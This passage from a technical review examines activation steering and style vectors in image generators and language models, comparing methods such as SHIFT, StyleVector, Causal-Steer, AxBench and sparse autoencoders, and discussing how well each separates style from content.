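SHIFT removed both styles and did less damage to other artists' styles than the alternatives. But the cut-off at 0.2 switches off the token steering for prompts far from the target style, so the good results for other artists may come more from that rule than from the vectors. The test also doesn't measure whether the images kept their subject. In a separate experiment on removing glasses, hats and smiles, the rest of the picture changed more as the steering strength increased, and Konovalova and colleagues say steering may alter pose, background or composition.

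### How much a fixed vector can do

Adding a style may be easier than removing it. Researchers computed steering vectors for PixArt, another diffusion transformer, as mean differences from 35 prompt pairs. They found that adding a vector was more reliable than subtracting it, possibly because the prompt keeps reinforcing the unwanted concept. Steering toward a style often raised CLIP similarity to the target more than naming the style in the prompt did. A vector for surprise, computed from prompts about people, also worked on a cat and combined smoothly with a vector for watercolour. The researchers applied the same vector to every patch of the image, and the vectors worked best for properties that affect the whole picture.

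Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, compared a fixed direction with a more flexible control. For each of several art styles, they trained a small network on about 250 images. It turns the prompt into a short code v, and the code changes the activations h of a frozen Stable Diffusion model by

s f(t) (γ(v) × ĥ + β(v))

Here ĥ is a normalised version of h, γ and β are learned maps, and s is the strength. The factor f(t) is close to zero in the early steps, which determine the layout, and rises in the later ones. Only the β term adds a vector, and that vector changes with the prompt. The γ term rescales the activations, as StyleGAN's "styles" do.

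Wu and Summa then extracted a single fixed direction from the changes this network made. When both methods kept images equally similar to the originals, the fixed direction moved them only about 69% as far towards the style as the network did. Wu and Summa conclude that good control of style must depend on the prompt. But the direction came from a network that had learned to use prompts, and a vector trained from the start to work alone might do better.

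For Art Nouveau, raising s from 0.5 to 1.5 in the flexible control increased the shift towards the style from 0.013 to 0.045, but also reduced similarity to the original picture from 0.97 to 0.87. Wu and Summa describe this as a trade-off between style and content, but they measured both with CLIP embeddings, which respond to style as well as content. Similarity would fall even if a photograph became a perfect Art Nouveau version of the same scene, so the drop does not measure how much content was lost.

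Meral and colleagues offer evidence that averaging can be a poor way to find a fixed vector. They studied image generators before and after *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for pictures with some desired quality. They tested how much of the improvement they could reproduce by adding constant vectors to the original generator. The vectors varied by layer and stage of denoising but were the same for every prompt and token.

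The average differences between the two generators' activations recovered 61–79% of the gain when the reward came from a model of human preferences, but only 22% of the gain in writing requested text correctly and 12% of the gain in arranging objects as asked. Vectors that Meral and colleagues instead trained to imitate the improved generator's output recovered 90–96% in all these cases. For one of the preference models, the average had nearly the right direction but was too short. For written text, almost all of the gain came from a component of the trained vector at right angles to the average.

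None of these rewards measures style specifically, although preference scores depend partly on a picture's general look. If style behaves like preference, the difference in means should have roughly the right direction, and its main error should be in length. The results for text and object arrangement suggest that even when a mean-difference vector fails, another constant vector may work better.

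### Directions from pictures

Prompts are too imprecise to control some aspects of style, such as the width of an outline. *Learn Once, Edit Anywhere* therefore learns directions from pairs of images before and after an edit. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (Reimann, Buchheim and Döllner, 2026) makes many such examples by running photographs through image filters at different settings. One filter imitates watercolour and has separate controls for outline width, fine detail, paint splatter and other properties.

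They fine-tune an added network on these pictures and the filter settings. During generation, this network predicts the noise in the same noisy image z twice, and the difference gives the editing vector

g = ε(z, setting k) − ε(z, setting 0)

Neither prediction uses a prompt. Since the training pictures look like watercolours even at setting 0, the subtraction cancels the general watercolour look and leaves the effect of the chosen control. The generator then adds a multiple of g to its usual noise prediction. As in Concept Algebra, the vector is specific to the noisy image, so only the procedure for computing it carries over from one subject to another. This lets the effect adapt to the scene, so the method mainly thickens the outlines of objects, while a conventional filter thickens every edge equally.

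The vector does not preserve content by itself. Small changes early in denoising could rearrange the whole picture, so Reimann and colleagues also fix the layout with a map of the original's edges and leave out g for the first 10% of the steps. In a user study of outlines, dark tones and local contrast, participants preferred their method in 50% of cases and InstructPix2Pix, which edits from written instructions, in 30%. For dark tones alone, participants preferred InstructPix2Pix by 41% to 33%. Reimann and colleagues' filter-based method changed pictures more smoothly as its strength increased, but the results were less similar to the originals, with a CLIP similarity of 0.894 against 0.907 for InstructPix2Pix.

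Trinh, Doi and Osanai (2025), in *SCAdapter*, look for style in the CLIP embedding of a reference picture. They took 10,000 photographs and paintings and made versions of them in 15 styles, including cubism, anime, winter and dusk. They then trained a content extractor C on the principle that averaging the embeddings of one scene in many styles cancels the styles. The style of any picture I is what remains:

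S(I) = CLIP(I) − C(I)

Subtracting a subject's average embedding over styles removes the content, leaving one style vector for all subjects, only to the extent that CLIP combines style and content additively. If an embedding is a sum a(s) + b(c), where s is the style and c is the content, the average over styles is ā + b(c), where ā is the average of a(s). Subtracting it leaves a(s) − ā, which is the same for every subject. Under the bilinear model of Tenenbaum and Freeman, an embedding is A(s) b(c), and the same subtraction leaves (A(s) − Ā) b(c), where Ā is the average of A(s). This still depends on the content.

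Trinh and colleagues also remove colour from a picture before extracting its content, so S(I) contains most of the colour information, including the subject's own colours.

The test of S used 900 images in 12 styles and a score that approaches 1 when each style forms a tight, separate cluster and is near 0 when the clusters overlap. S scored 0.171, compared with 0.168 for the best earlier method. A version of S trained on 10 styles instead of 15 scored 0.153. So the subtraction works about as well as existing style embeddings, but pictures in the same style still have widely differing vectors.

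The complete system did better at transferring styles to photographs and slightly better at transferring artistic styles. Its combined score for artistic transfer, where lower is better, was 28.5, against 28.8 for the next-best method and 41.5 for DiffStyle, which uses h-space. It is hard to tell from these scores how much the subtraction contributes, because the system also trains new attention layers, fixes the layout with an edge map or a similar guide, and feeds style only into the part of the U-Net that earlier work had linked to it. The reported ablations remove some of the other components but keep the subtraction.

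### Text encoder or image generator

Many of these directions start as a difference between two pieces of text, so they may reflect how a text encoder represents a style more than how the generator renders it. In SHIFT, adding "in cyberpunk style" to a prompt changes the text tokens before the generator runs. Konovalova and colleagues report that linear classifiers could detect a concept in the text stream at the first denoising step with an average score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Even after the first block, every concept scored at least 0.87. But the prompts with the concept all contained its name, so the classifiers may have needed only to detect the extra words.

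Several other results from SHIFT fit this explanation. Vectors computed on FLUX.1 [schnell] worked about as well on FLUX.1 [dev], and the two generators use the same kinds of text encoder. Steering the first few blocks lowered the Snoopy score to 21.7, while steering the last few lowered it only to 26.2. The early blocks are closest to the text encoder, though changes made there also pass through more later blocks.

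The text encoder can't fully explain the effect. Changing only the pooled CLIP embedding lowered the Snoopy score from 28.0 to 26.5, so most of the effect came from steering the tokens inside the generator. SHIFT also lowered the score from 24.6 to 17.0 when the prompt said "Charlie Brown's dog" instead of "Snoopy". The vector must therefore capture more than a particular word, although a good text encoder would also place the name and the description close together.

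A vector can act through the text stream without merely describing the prompt. Meral and colleagues steered both the image and text streams of Stable Diffusion 3.5, then made the image tokens attend to the text tokens of the unsteered generator. Most of the gains in preference and written text disappeared, so the vectors had worked mainly through the text tokens. But these vectors came from comparing two versions of an image generator on the same prompts, so they reflected a change in the generator.

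Style directions computed from pictures don't depend on how a prompt is worded, but they can still depend on the encoder. SCAdapter's style vector is a direction in CLIP, and trained layers have to convert it into a form the generator can use. Reimann and colleagues' vector comes from a denoising network with no prompt, but that network had to learn the filter's effects first. A cleaner test would be to compute one vector from paired prompts and another from paired pictures of the same style, at the same layer of an unchanged generator. If the two vectors pointed the same way and had the same effect on new subjects, the direction would be unlikely to come from the text encoder alone.

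## Moving text along a style direction

With image models, it was hard to tell whether a style direction came from the text encoder or the generator. A language model has no such division, because the same layers process the prompt and generate the answer. Researchers can record activations while the model processes texts in some style, then add the resulting vector to its activations while it generates new text. As with images, the main difficulty is that examples of two styles usually also differ in content.

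### Building a style vector

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) describe the basic method in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*. They ran a model on a labelled collection of texts and, at each layer, subtracted the mean activations for texts in all other styles from the mean activations for texts in one style. While the model answers a new prompt, they add a multiple of each layer's vector to that layer's activations. Because each vector compares one style with all the others together, they don't need to know what style the answer would otherwise have had.

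Konen and colleagues used Alpaca-7B, an early chat model based on Meta's LLaMA, and three collections of text: 542,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, either positive or negative; about 5,000 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of six emotions; and 18,395 sentences from Shakespeare with modern translations. Probes distinguished positive from negative reviews almost perfectly at layers 18 to 20, so they steered those layers.

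They also tried a slower method. For each example sentence, they adjusted a vector until adding it made the model produce that sentence from an empty prompt, and then averaged these vectors by style. This took about 150 hours for the Yelp reviews and gave only 470 usable vectors. Recording activations took at most 8 hours per dataset, and the resulting vectors had a stronger effect.

Konen and colleagues tested the vectors on 99 prompts and scored the answers with automatic classifiers. Steering shifted the sentiment and emotion of answers to subjective prompts, such as "Describe a piece of artwork", but had almost no effect on answers to factual ones, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?". For comparison, they asked for the sentiment or emotion in the prompt itself, with a sentence such as "Write the answer in a positive manner". This barely changed sentiment but had a much larger effect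 on emotion. The comparison is a weak test of prompting because it used only one fixed sentence and an early chat model.

Steering with the Yelp vectors often made the model write about food. When it was steered towards positive sentiment and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, it described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. Both groups of texts were restaurant reviews, so the subtraction should have removed the general topic of restaurants. But if satisfied customers write more about the food and dissatisfied ones more about the service, food becomes part of the positive direction, much as cats became part of the watercolour direction in the toy example.

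The Shakespeare collection controls content better because every sentence has a modern counterpart, but the only evidence that its vector can steer the model is a pair of sample answers to a request to define happiness. When steered towards modern English, the model mentioned contentment and a sense of purpose. When steered towards Shakespeare, it described a soul "freed from the bondage of sorrow" that commends itself to the Lord. The religious content may appear because the model associates old-fashioned English with piety, in which case even perfectly matched examples would not separate the two. A mismatch between the paired texts is an unlikely cause.

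### Human ratings of steered emotion

Konen's research group later tested whether people notice the effect. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments and added them at every layer of a Llama 3 model. They generated answers to 19 prompts at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each of 190 participants read the answers to one prompt and rated each answer from 0 to 7 on how strongly it expressed each of the six emotions and how comprehensible it was.

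| Target emotion | Mean rating, unsteered | Mean rating at strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

For most emotions, comprehensibility stayed steady up to a strength of about 0.15 to 0.2 and then fell, most steeply for disgust and surprise. The disgust rating peaked at a strength where the text was already harder to follow. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, adjusted for each emotion. Surprise had 5,839 comments, compared with 814 for fear, so a shortage of examples does not explain the failure with surprise.

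The vectors also increased emotions other than the target. Participants rated texts steered towards anger as more disgusted and sadder, as well as angrier. An automatic classifier mostly missed this overlap, although its scores for the target emotion correlated with the human ratings (0.78 on average). Automatic scores can therefore adequately measure the intended change while missing unintended ones.

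Diallo and colleagues define style as a manner of expression that doesn't change the facts, but participants did not judge whether the steered answers kept the same content. The ratings therefore show that emotion can be steered in a way people perceive, but not whether it can be separated from content.

### The same instructions with and without a style prompt

One way to hold content fixed is to give the model the same request twice, as Xu and Sheng (2026) did with 10,000 instructions in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*.

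1. Run each instruction alone, then with a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that asks for a style.
2. At each layer, subtract the two activations at the final token. Average the differences over all the instructions and scale the result to length 1.
3. Apply each layer's vector in turn, and have GPT-4 choose the one that produces the style best. Call it r.
4. Change every weight matrix W that writes into the model's running activations:

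W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

Unlike steering, this edit amplifies the component that a matrix's output already has along r. If the original output is y, the new output is y + α (r · y) r. With α = 1.2, a component of 0.5 along r becomes 1.1, and a component of −0.5 becomes −1.1. Steering would add the same amount to both. The edit is closer to the image sliders, which also change weights and affect each input differently. The edit's success is evidence that r matters for style, but not that adding a fixed vector would have the same effect.

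Using identical instructions cancels the topic of the request, but not the content of the system prompt. The pessimism prompt, for example, included opinions as well as a tone, telling the model to regard human existence as meaningless and technology as accelerated destruction. When Xu and Sheng applied a pessimism vector to a model that describes images, its description of a street changed in substance. It no longer mentioned pedestrians and rows of shops, and mentioned stone lions and red columns instead.

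The experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. GPT-4 rated the quality of the answers and judged whether each was in the requested style. The table also includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers.

| Method | Quality, out of 10 | Answers in the style |
|---|---|---|
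| Unmodified model | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| DPO | 7.71 | 82% |
| Weight edit | 7.13 | 95% |
| Weight edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 96% |

The system prompt scored higher than the edit on both measures in Xu and Sheng's own figures, although they write that the edit achieves substantially higher style adherence. The edit produced the style more consistently than DPO, with some loss of quality and a drop of a few points on a test of truthfulness. The judge was lenient, since its instructions were to answer "no" only if a response clearly lacked the style.

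Adding two vectors produced mixtures of styles, reaching 95% for pessimistic and poetic and 92% for emoji and poetic. The same comparison lists a system prompt at 75%, but this figure deserves little weight because Xu and Sheng also say that prompts are not a readily applicable baseline for mixtures. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested four ways of combining up to four vectors. With each method, the intended traits became weaker and the text less coherent as they added vectors. The two successful mixtures are therefore limited evidence that styles combine freely.

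### A user's own texts against neutral ones

*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces StyleVector, which extracts a person's style from examples because style is hard to describe in a system prompt. Suppose a user has written headlines for a set of articles. GPT-3.5 writes a neutral headline for each one, and Llama-2 processes each article twice, once followed by the user's headline and once by the neutral one. The average difference between the final-token activations is the user's style vector. During generation, Zhang and colleagues add a multiple of this vector to each new token's activation at one layer.

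Both headlines are for the same article, but they may include different facts from it. Every user's vector also includes whatever generally sets human writing apart from GPT-3.5's. Probes distinguished users' texts from GPT-3.5's with a score above 0.85 at every layer, where 0.5 is chance. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of user-specific style, but the probes may have detected only that a person wrote the text. Steering with another user's vector would help test this, because a vector that captured only human writing in general should work about equally well for everyone.

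The main tests measured how much the generated text overlapped with what the user had written. One measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. StyleVector had the highest score on all six tasks. For titles of academic papers, it raised ROUGE-L from 0.109 to 0.137. Fine-tuning a separate adapter for each user reached 0.110, and putting two of the user's earlier texts in the prompt lowered the score to about 0.09. For abstracts, StyleVector made almost no difference (0.2056 to 0.2060). Word overlap also rewards matching content and length, so these gains don't reflect style alone. StyleVector has a clearer advantage in storage, since it needs about 0.01 megabytes per user, compared with 17 for an adapter.

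One example gives more direct evidence about style. A user often wrote headlines with a colon and phrases like "tips for". For an article on internet safety, the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". Zhang and colleagues then had GPT rewrite the user's old headlines in an exclamatory tone and recomputed the vector, and the new headline ended with an exclamation mark. When the rewrites removed colons, the new headline had no colon. This is the right kind of control because the rewrites changed the headlines' form while largely keeping their subjects, but it covers only one user. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simple subtraction may not fully separate style from content.

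### Comparing a model with and without an adapter

Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, tried to avoid the need for matched texts. They train one LoRA adapter on formal texts and another on informal ones. The training also pulls together the representations of texts in the same style and pushes apart those of texts in different styles. They then give the same input d to the model with and without the adapter, and subtract:

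x(d) = f(adapted model, d) − f(original model, d)

Here f is the average activation over the tokens of the answer. Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of the informal differences, keep the first eight principal components, and take the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the differences. A few unusual examples affect it less than they would a mean.

Using the same input for both versions cancels the content of the question, but not any content the adapter has learned. If the formal training texts were mostly legal letters, the adapter would learn legal content as well as formality. The training objective would reward this, because legal content would help distinguish the two collections. The average also includes generated tokens, so some of the difference may reflect the two versions writing different answers.

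The formality experiment could not reveal this weakness because its training texts came from 16,000 matched pairs of formal and informal sentences. A second experiment, on conceptual complexity, better tested whether the method works without matched texts. In one variant, Wang and colleagues trained the adapter only on simple answers and still obtained a vector that could make answers either simpler or more complex.

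GPT-4.1 rated the formality of text from Qwen2.5-7B on a scale of 1 to 10. When steering towards formal text, the method scored 8.61, against 6.83 for an ordinary difference in means. When steering towards informal text, where lower is better, the two scored nearly the same, at 2.22 and 2.30. For complexity, removing parts of the method showed which parts mattered most.

| Version | Difficulty when steered to complex | Difficulty when steered to simple |
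|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.42 | 2.77 |
| No contrastive training | 8.24 | 3.01 |
| No subtraction of the original model | 7.90 | 2.85 |
| Final token only | 4.26 | 4.73 |

The subtraction meant to cancel content helped only modestly. Averaging over all the tokens mattered far more, which makes sense if the style of a passage is spread over many words. *Where Steering Signals Come From*, another 2026 study, examines the choice of tokens for steering in general, comparing final-token activations with averages over the prompt, the answer or both.

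Three human judges also ranked the answers to 50 questions by style and quality combined. They preferred Causal-Steer in 65% of cases for complex answers and 59% for simple ones, compared with 23% and 26% for the difference in means.

Conceptual complexity is only partly a matter of style. When the question was whether electric and magnetic fields affect space and time, the simple answer compared spacetime to a trampoline, while the complex one discussed quantum gravity. Across the test, GPT-4.1 rated the simple answers as less accurate, at 6.85 compared with 8.59. Using the complexity vector to make an answer more complex also tended to make it more formal, and using the formality vector to make it more formal tended to make it more complex. Wang and colleagues regard this association as natural, but it means that neither vector changes one property alone.

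### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Users can usually ask for a style, so steering needs some advantage over a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. An AI judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that ignores the instruction gets zero however strongly it expresses the concept.

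Prompting scored 0.89 on average, the best form of fine-tuning 0.74, and difference in means 0.24. A linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly (0.94, where 0.5 is chance), but steering along its direction scored only 0.10. ReFT-r1, which trains a direction for detection and steering together, reached 0.54. As with the vectors that Meral and colleagues trained for image generators, a single direction seems able to do more than the difference-in-means result suggests.

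AxBench is not mainly a test of style, though; its concepts include topics such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example prompt in the same format, which asks for references to programming in an answer about making a cake. A prompt can get the model to work programming into a recipe sensibly, while a fixed vector pushes every token towards programming. Making the recipe formal would require no new subject matter, so prompting may have less of an advantage there.

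*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared the two methods on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. An AI judge scored how strongly the answers showed each target behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Persona types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

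Results for style and formatting varied. Steering worked for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than prompting. Across all trials, steered answers scored 44 for relevance to the question and 49 for coherence, while prompted answers scored about 80 and 88. Relevance and coherence fell steadily as Bas and Novak increased the steering strength, so these averages may understate what a weaker setting could achieve. They also found that a larger difference between the positive and negative examples did not predict better steering (correlation −0.05), which is another reason not to assume that a style can be steered because it can be read from a model's activations.

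Two newer methods narrow the gap by making steering act more like a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) observes that a prompt affects some tokens more than others, so it keeps a single direction but trains a small model to estimate how strongly to steer each token. This compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on personas, though prompting remained better for complex instructions. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steers only a few tokens, sometimes just one, and reports that this often keeps much of the effect with less damage to the model's other abilities. Later tokens can attend to the steered ones, much as they attend to a prompt.

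Steering can still be useful when prompting produces the style just as well. Users can adjust the steering strength gradually by changing a number, and steering can use examples of a style that nobody has described. *DimSteer* (2026) gives writers this kind of control through sliders, which it finds by sampling a model's own answers, as in Mallavarapu and Gu's work.

### From sentiment and emotion to register and voice

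Much of the early evidence concerns sentiment and emotion, and Tikhonov and Yamshchikov's objection applies directly to it. Konen and colleagues asked a model for an anecdote about a holiday. It described a relaxing family trip to the beach when steered towards positive sentiment, and racist abuse and a physical attack when steered towards negative sentiment. Steering therefore changed the events in the anecdote as well as its sentiment.

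Emotion is harder to classify as style or content, because people can report the same delayed train calmly or angrily. But steering towards an emotion can also change the message. In Konen and colleagues' example of a reply to a rude customer, steering towards joy produced an apology and an offer of help, while steering towards anger produced a demand for respect. These replies differ in content as well as tone. Success with sentiment or emotion is therefore weak evidence that a model can change its style while saying the same thing.

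Register, the level of formality a speaker chooses for an occasion, fits the stricter definition better and is comparatively easy to steer. Subbiah and colleagues built vectors for 36 traits by having models answer the same questions under opposite instructions. In each of two models, the ten most steerable traits included formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and step-by-step structure. Rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet were in the bottom ten for both.

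Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text and are already common in the model's writing. A fixed vector pushes every token in the same way, which suits formality because almost any word can be more or less formal. Rhyme, however, depends on particular words at the ends of lines, which the model has to prepare for.

A vector that works well on short questions may not work on other tasks. When Subbiah and colleagues applied their vectors to emails and summaries, many became less effective, particularly in summaries. Second-person narration transferred poorly in both models, while the tweet style became much stronger. Part of the change may come from the measurement, because a different AI judge scored the emails and summaries on a different scale.

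*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) tested whether control of informality transfers between languages. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and steered with the vectors linked to informality. These shifted formality in nine languages, including Amharic and Georgian, which were not used to choose the vectors. About 90% of the outputs stayed in the intended language. Most of the others switched to English, especially when steering towards informality, so the vectors evidently encode some English as well as formality.

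The evidence is weakest for an individual voice. Bas and Novak attribute the poor results for public figures to the knowledge needed to imitate them, such as details of Marie Curie's life. When Xu and Sheng edited a model to act as a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids, it lacked the expertise that a prompt could bring out. Both tests combine how a person writes with what they know, so the failures do not rule out a direction for writing style alone. A fairer test would keep the facts of a passage fixed and change only the author's style. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* moves towards this by building separate vectors for six aspects of an author's style, using paraphrases that each isolate one aspect.

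## Which parts of a network carry style

To steer a model, researchers have to choose where in the network to add the vector, often by trial and error. If some parts of a network handle style and others handle content, researchers could change the style parts and leave the content alone. Most of the evidence on whether networks divide this way comes from image generators, because the prompt enters them at many layers and researchers can change it at some layers while keeping it the same at others.

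### Giving some layers a different prompt

In a U-Net generator, every cross-attention layer normally receives the same encoded prompt. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) gave a different prompt to a small window of neighbouring layers. Most layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while the window receives "a house in the style of painting". If Van Gogh's style disappears, the layers in the window control it. Basu and colleagues tried windows along the whole network and looked for the smallest one that lowered the picture's CLIP similarity to the original prompt far enough. They also searched for the layers that control objects and facts, such as who the British monarch is. The table shows the first layer of each window.

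| Generator | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

Two layers were enough to control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and three of 70 in SDXL, a larger version. But these layers don't always handle style alone. In SDXL, layers around 45 also handle facts, and in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the ranges of layers that control style and objects start at the same layer. In DeepFloyd, another image generator, the controlling layer depended on the prompt, with layer 6 controlling the British monarch and layer 12 the US president. The CLIP score doesn't measure whether a house stayed the same when its style changed.

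Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended the test to diffusion transformers, using a collection of 1,108 artists. To avoid trying every window, they first measured how much the artist's name contributes to the image at each layer. The contribution of word token j to image token i is

‖Σ a_h(i, j) v_h(j) W_h‖, summed over attention heads h

where a_h is the attention weight, v_h the vector that the head computes from the word, and W_h the matrix that writes the result into the image token. The name scores highly where image tokens attend to it strongly and receive a large vector from it. Zarei and colleagues then replaced the name with a neutral phrase in the highest-scoring blocks.

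In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, withholding an artist's name from four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style typically required withholding his name from six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's required about 12. These counts depend on a threshold for CSD similarity. Withholding the name from six blocks reduced average similarity modestly, from 0.848 to 0.778. Even the best six adjacent blocks, found by exhaustive search, reduced it only to 0.767.

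### What "located here" can mean

Basu and colleagues also tried *causal tracing*, which corrupts the prompt and then restores one layer's activations from an uncorrupted run to see whether the original picture returns. In the U-Nets of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, layers throughout the network had some effect, and no small group stood out as it had in the prompt-swapping test. The text encoders of these two models each had a single decisive layer, but SDXL's did not.

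Swapping the prompt at a layer and adding a vector there can give different results, because the first shows where the network reads the style from the prompt and the second shows where the style is easy to alter. Suppose layer 5 copies "watercolour" from the prompt into the image activations, layer 7 passes them on unchanged, and layer 9 turns them into soft edges and paper grain. Swapping the prompt at layer 5 removes the style. Swapping it at layer 9 does nothing, even though layer 9 stores the information about how watercolours look. Adding a vector at layer 7 also produces a watercolour, because layer 9 acts on the result, even though layer 7 neither reads the style from the prompt nor stores it.

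Deleting each layer's own contribution rules out layer 7, which has none, but deleting that of either layer 5 or layer 9 removes the watercolour style. To tell these two apart, a researcher can delete one of them and insert activations from an ordinary watercolour run at layer 7. The style returns if layer 5 is deleted, because layer 9 can still render it, but not if layer 9 is deleted. Neither prompt swapping nor steering alone can therefore show where a style is stored.

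This distinction may explain why two results on FLUX seem to conflict. SHIFT removed styles by steering text tokens in the first 19 blocks, but *SplitFlux* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that swapping the prompt in the same blocks never changed the object or colour in the picture. The likely reason is that the later blocks in *SplitFlux* still received the original prompt's tokens, while SHIFT's altered tokens continued into the later blocks. If so, the prompt's representation is easy to alter in the early blocks but affects the image in the later ones.

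Yang and colleagues found a sharp division between later blocks that affect the object and those that affect its colour. Swapping the prompt in blocks 20 to 29 changed the object in all 100 test images and the colour in none, while swapping it in blocks 30 to 57 changed the colour in 95% and the object in none. However, their "style" prompts differed only in a colour word, as in a photo of a red or a blue object. An object's colour is often part of the content, so the test provides little evidence about brushwork or artistic style.

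### Training a style into a few blocks

B-LoRA, a method from 2024, uses this kind of division to separate the style and content of a single picture. *ConsisLoRA* (2025) describes B-LoRA as training small weight corrections for two blocks of SDXL, one for content and one for style. A user can then apply the style correction alone or combine it with content from another picture.

A single picture shows one subject in one style, so it is impossible to determine from the picture alone which features belong to the subject and which to the style. The separation has to come from the choice of blocks and the training procedure. If the separation works, it shows that these blocks are convenient places to add a style, but not that the original network stored styles there.

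Later work found the split too coarse. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) reports that B-LoRA could not recover how the subject would look without the style, and divides the network more finely. According to *ConsisLoRA*, content leaks into the style correction when the content and style corrections are trained together, so it trains the content correction first, then freezes it. *CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) still trains content and style on separate sets of layers, but adds markers to the prompt to guide training.

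Yang and colleagues saw the same problem at the boundary they had found in FLUX. When they used only the corrections for the content blocks, the subject often lost its identity or structure. Adding the corrections for blocks 30, 31 and 32 gradually restored it but also brought in more of the style, so they limited how much blocks 30 and 31 could learn. An AI judge preferred the content of their method's images in 67.5% of comparisons, against 17.5% for simpler training on FLUX, 15% for UnZipLoRA and none for B-LoRA. UnZipLoRA and B-LoRA use SDXL, so part of the gap may come from the generator. CLIP similarity to the style reference was almost the same for all four methods (0.658 to 0.666).

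### Sparse autoencoders

A block can contain many unrelated directions, and a sparse autoencoder tries to find them individually. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of coefficients s, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

s = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Here W is a learned matrix and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The vectors f₁ to fₙ, called *features*, form the dictionary. Training needs no labels and adjusts all these parts to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², usually with an extra term that revives features that have stopped responding. Each feature is a direction, so adding a multiple of one to an activation is ordinary steering.

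A sparse feature can still mix style with subject. In the toy model, where the first number represents the subject and the second the style, the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) together can rebuild the activation (3, 4). So can a single feature at (0.6, 0.8), with a coefficient of 5. If that subject often appears in that style in the training pictures, training for sparsity can favour the mixed feature because it replaces two active features with one. The same kind of imbalance that mixed cats into the watercolour direction can therefore also mix subjects into the dictionary's style features.

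### The style block of SDXL

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate a picture in one step. They removed the contribution of each of the 11 U-Net blocks that read the prompt, one at a time, and chose the four with the largest effects: down.2.1 in the shrinking half, mid.0 at the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the enlarging half. Removing down.2.1 changed the whole composition. Most colours and textures seemed to come from up.0.1, which users already called the "style" block. Removing blocks tests their effects directly, but the evidence consists of a few sample pictures.

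For each block, researchers trained a dictionary of 5,120 features, with 160 active at a time, on what the block adds to the activations. They then transferred features between paired pictures.

1. Generate two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as a bunny and a pig.
2. Use a segmentation model to mark the relevant region of each picture.
3. For each feature, compute its share of all feature activity in the pig region and subtract its share in the bunny region.
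4. Generate the bunny again, adding the features most typical of the pig and subtracting those most typical of the bunny.

The nine kinds of edit were changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing the content, pose, colour, material, background or style. Each kind had 20 to 47 pairs, which the researchers checked by hand. They measured CLIP similarity to the new prompt and visual distance from the original picture. They compared the features with individual neurons and with plain steering, which transfers the whole activation instead of selected features.

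For a given amount of visual change, features brought images closer to the new prompt than neurons or steering did in every category except deleting objects. But Surkov and colleagues also call steering "highly effective", and transferring more features brought the results closer to those of steering, which makes sense because all the active features nearly add up to the original activation. The dictionary allows finer edits, but the raw activations could already produce much of the effect. Both methods also took their values from a matching picture, so the test does not show that one fixed vector can restyle any subject.

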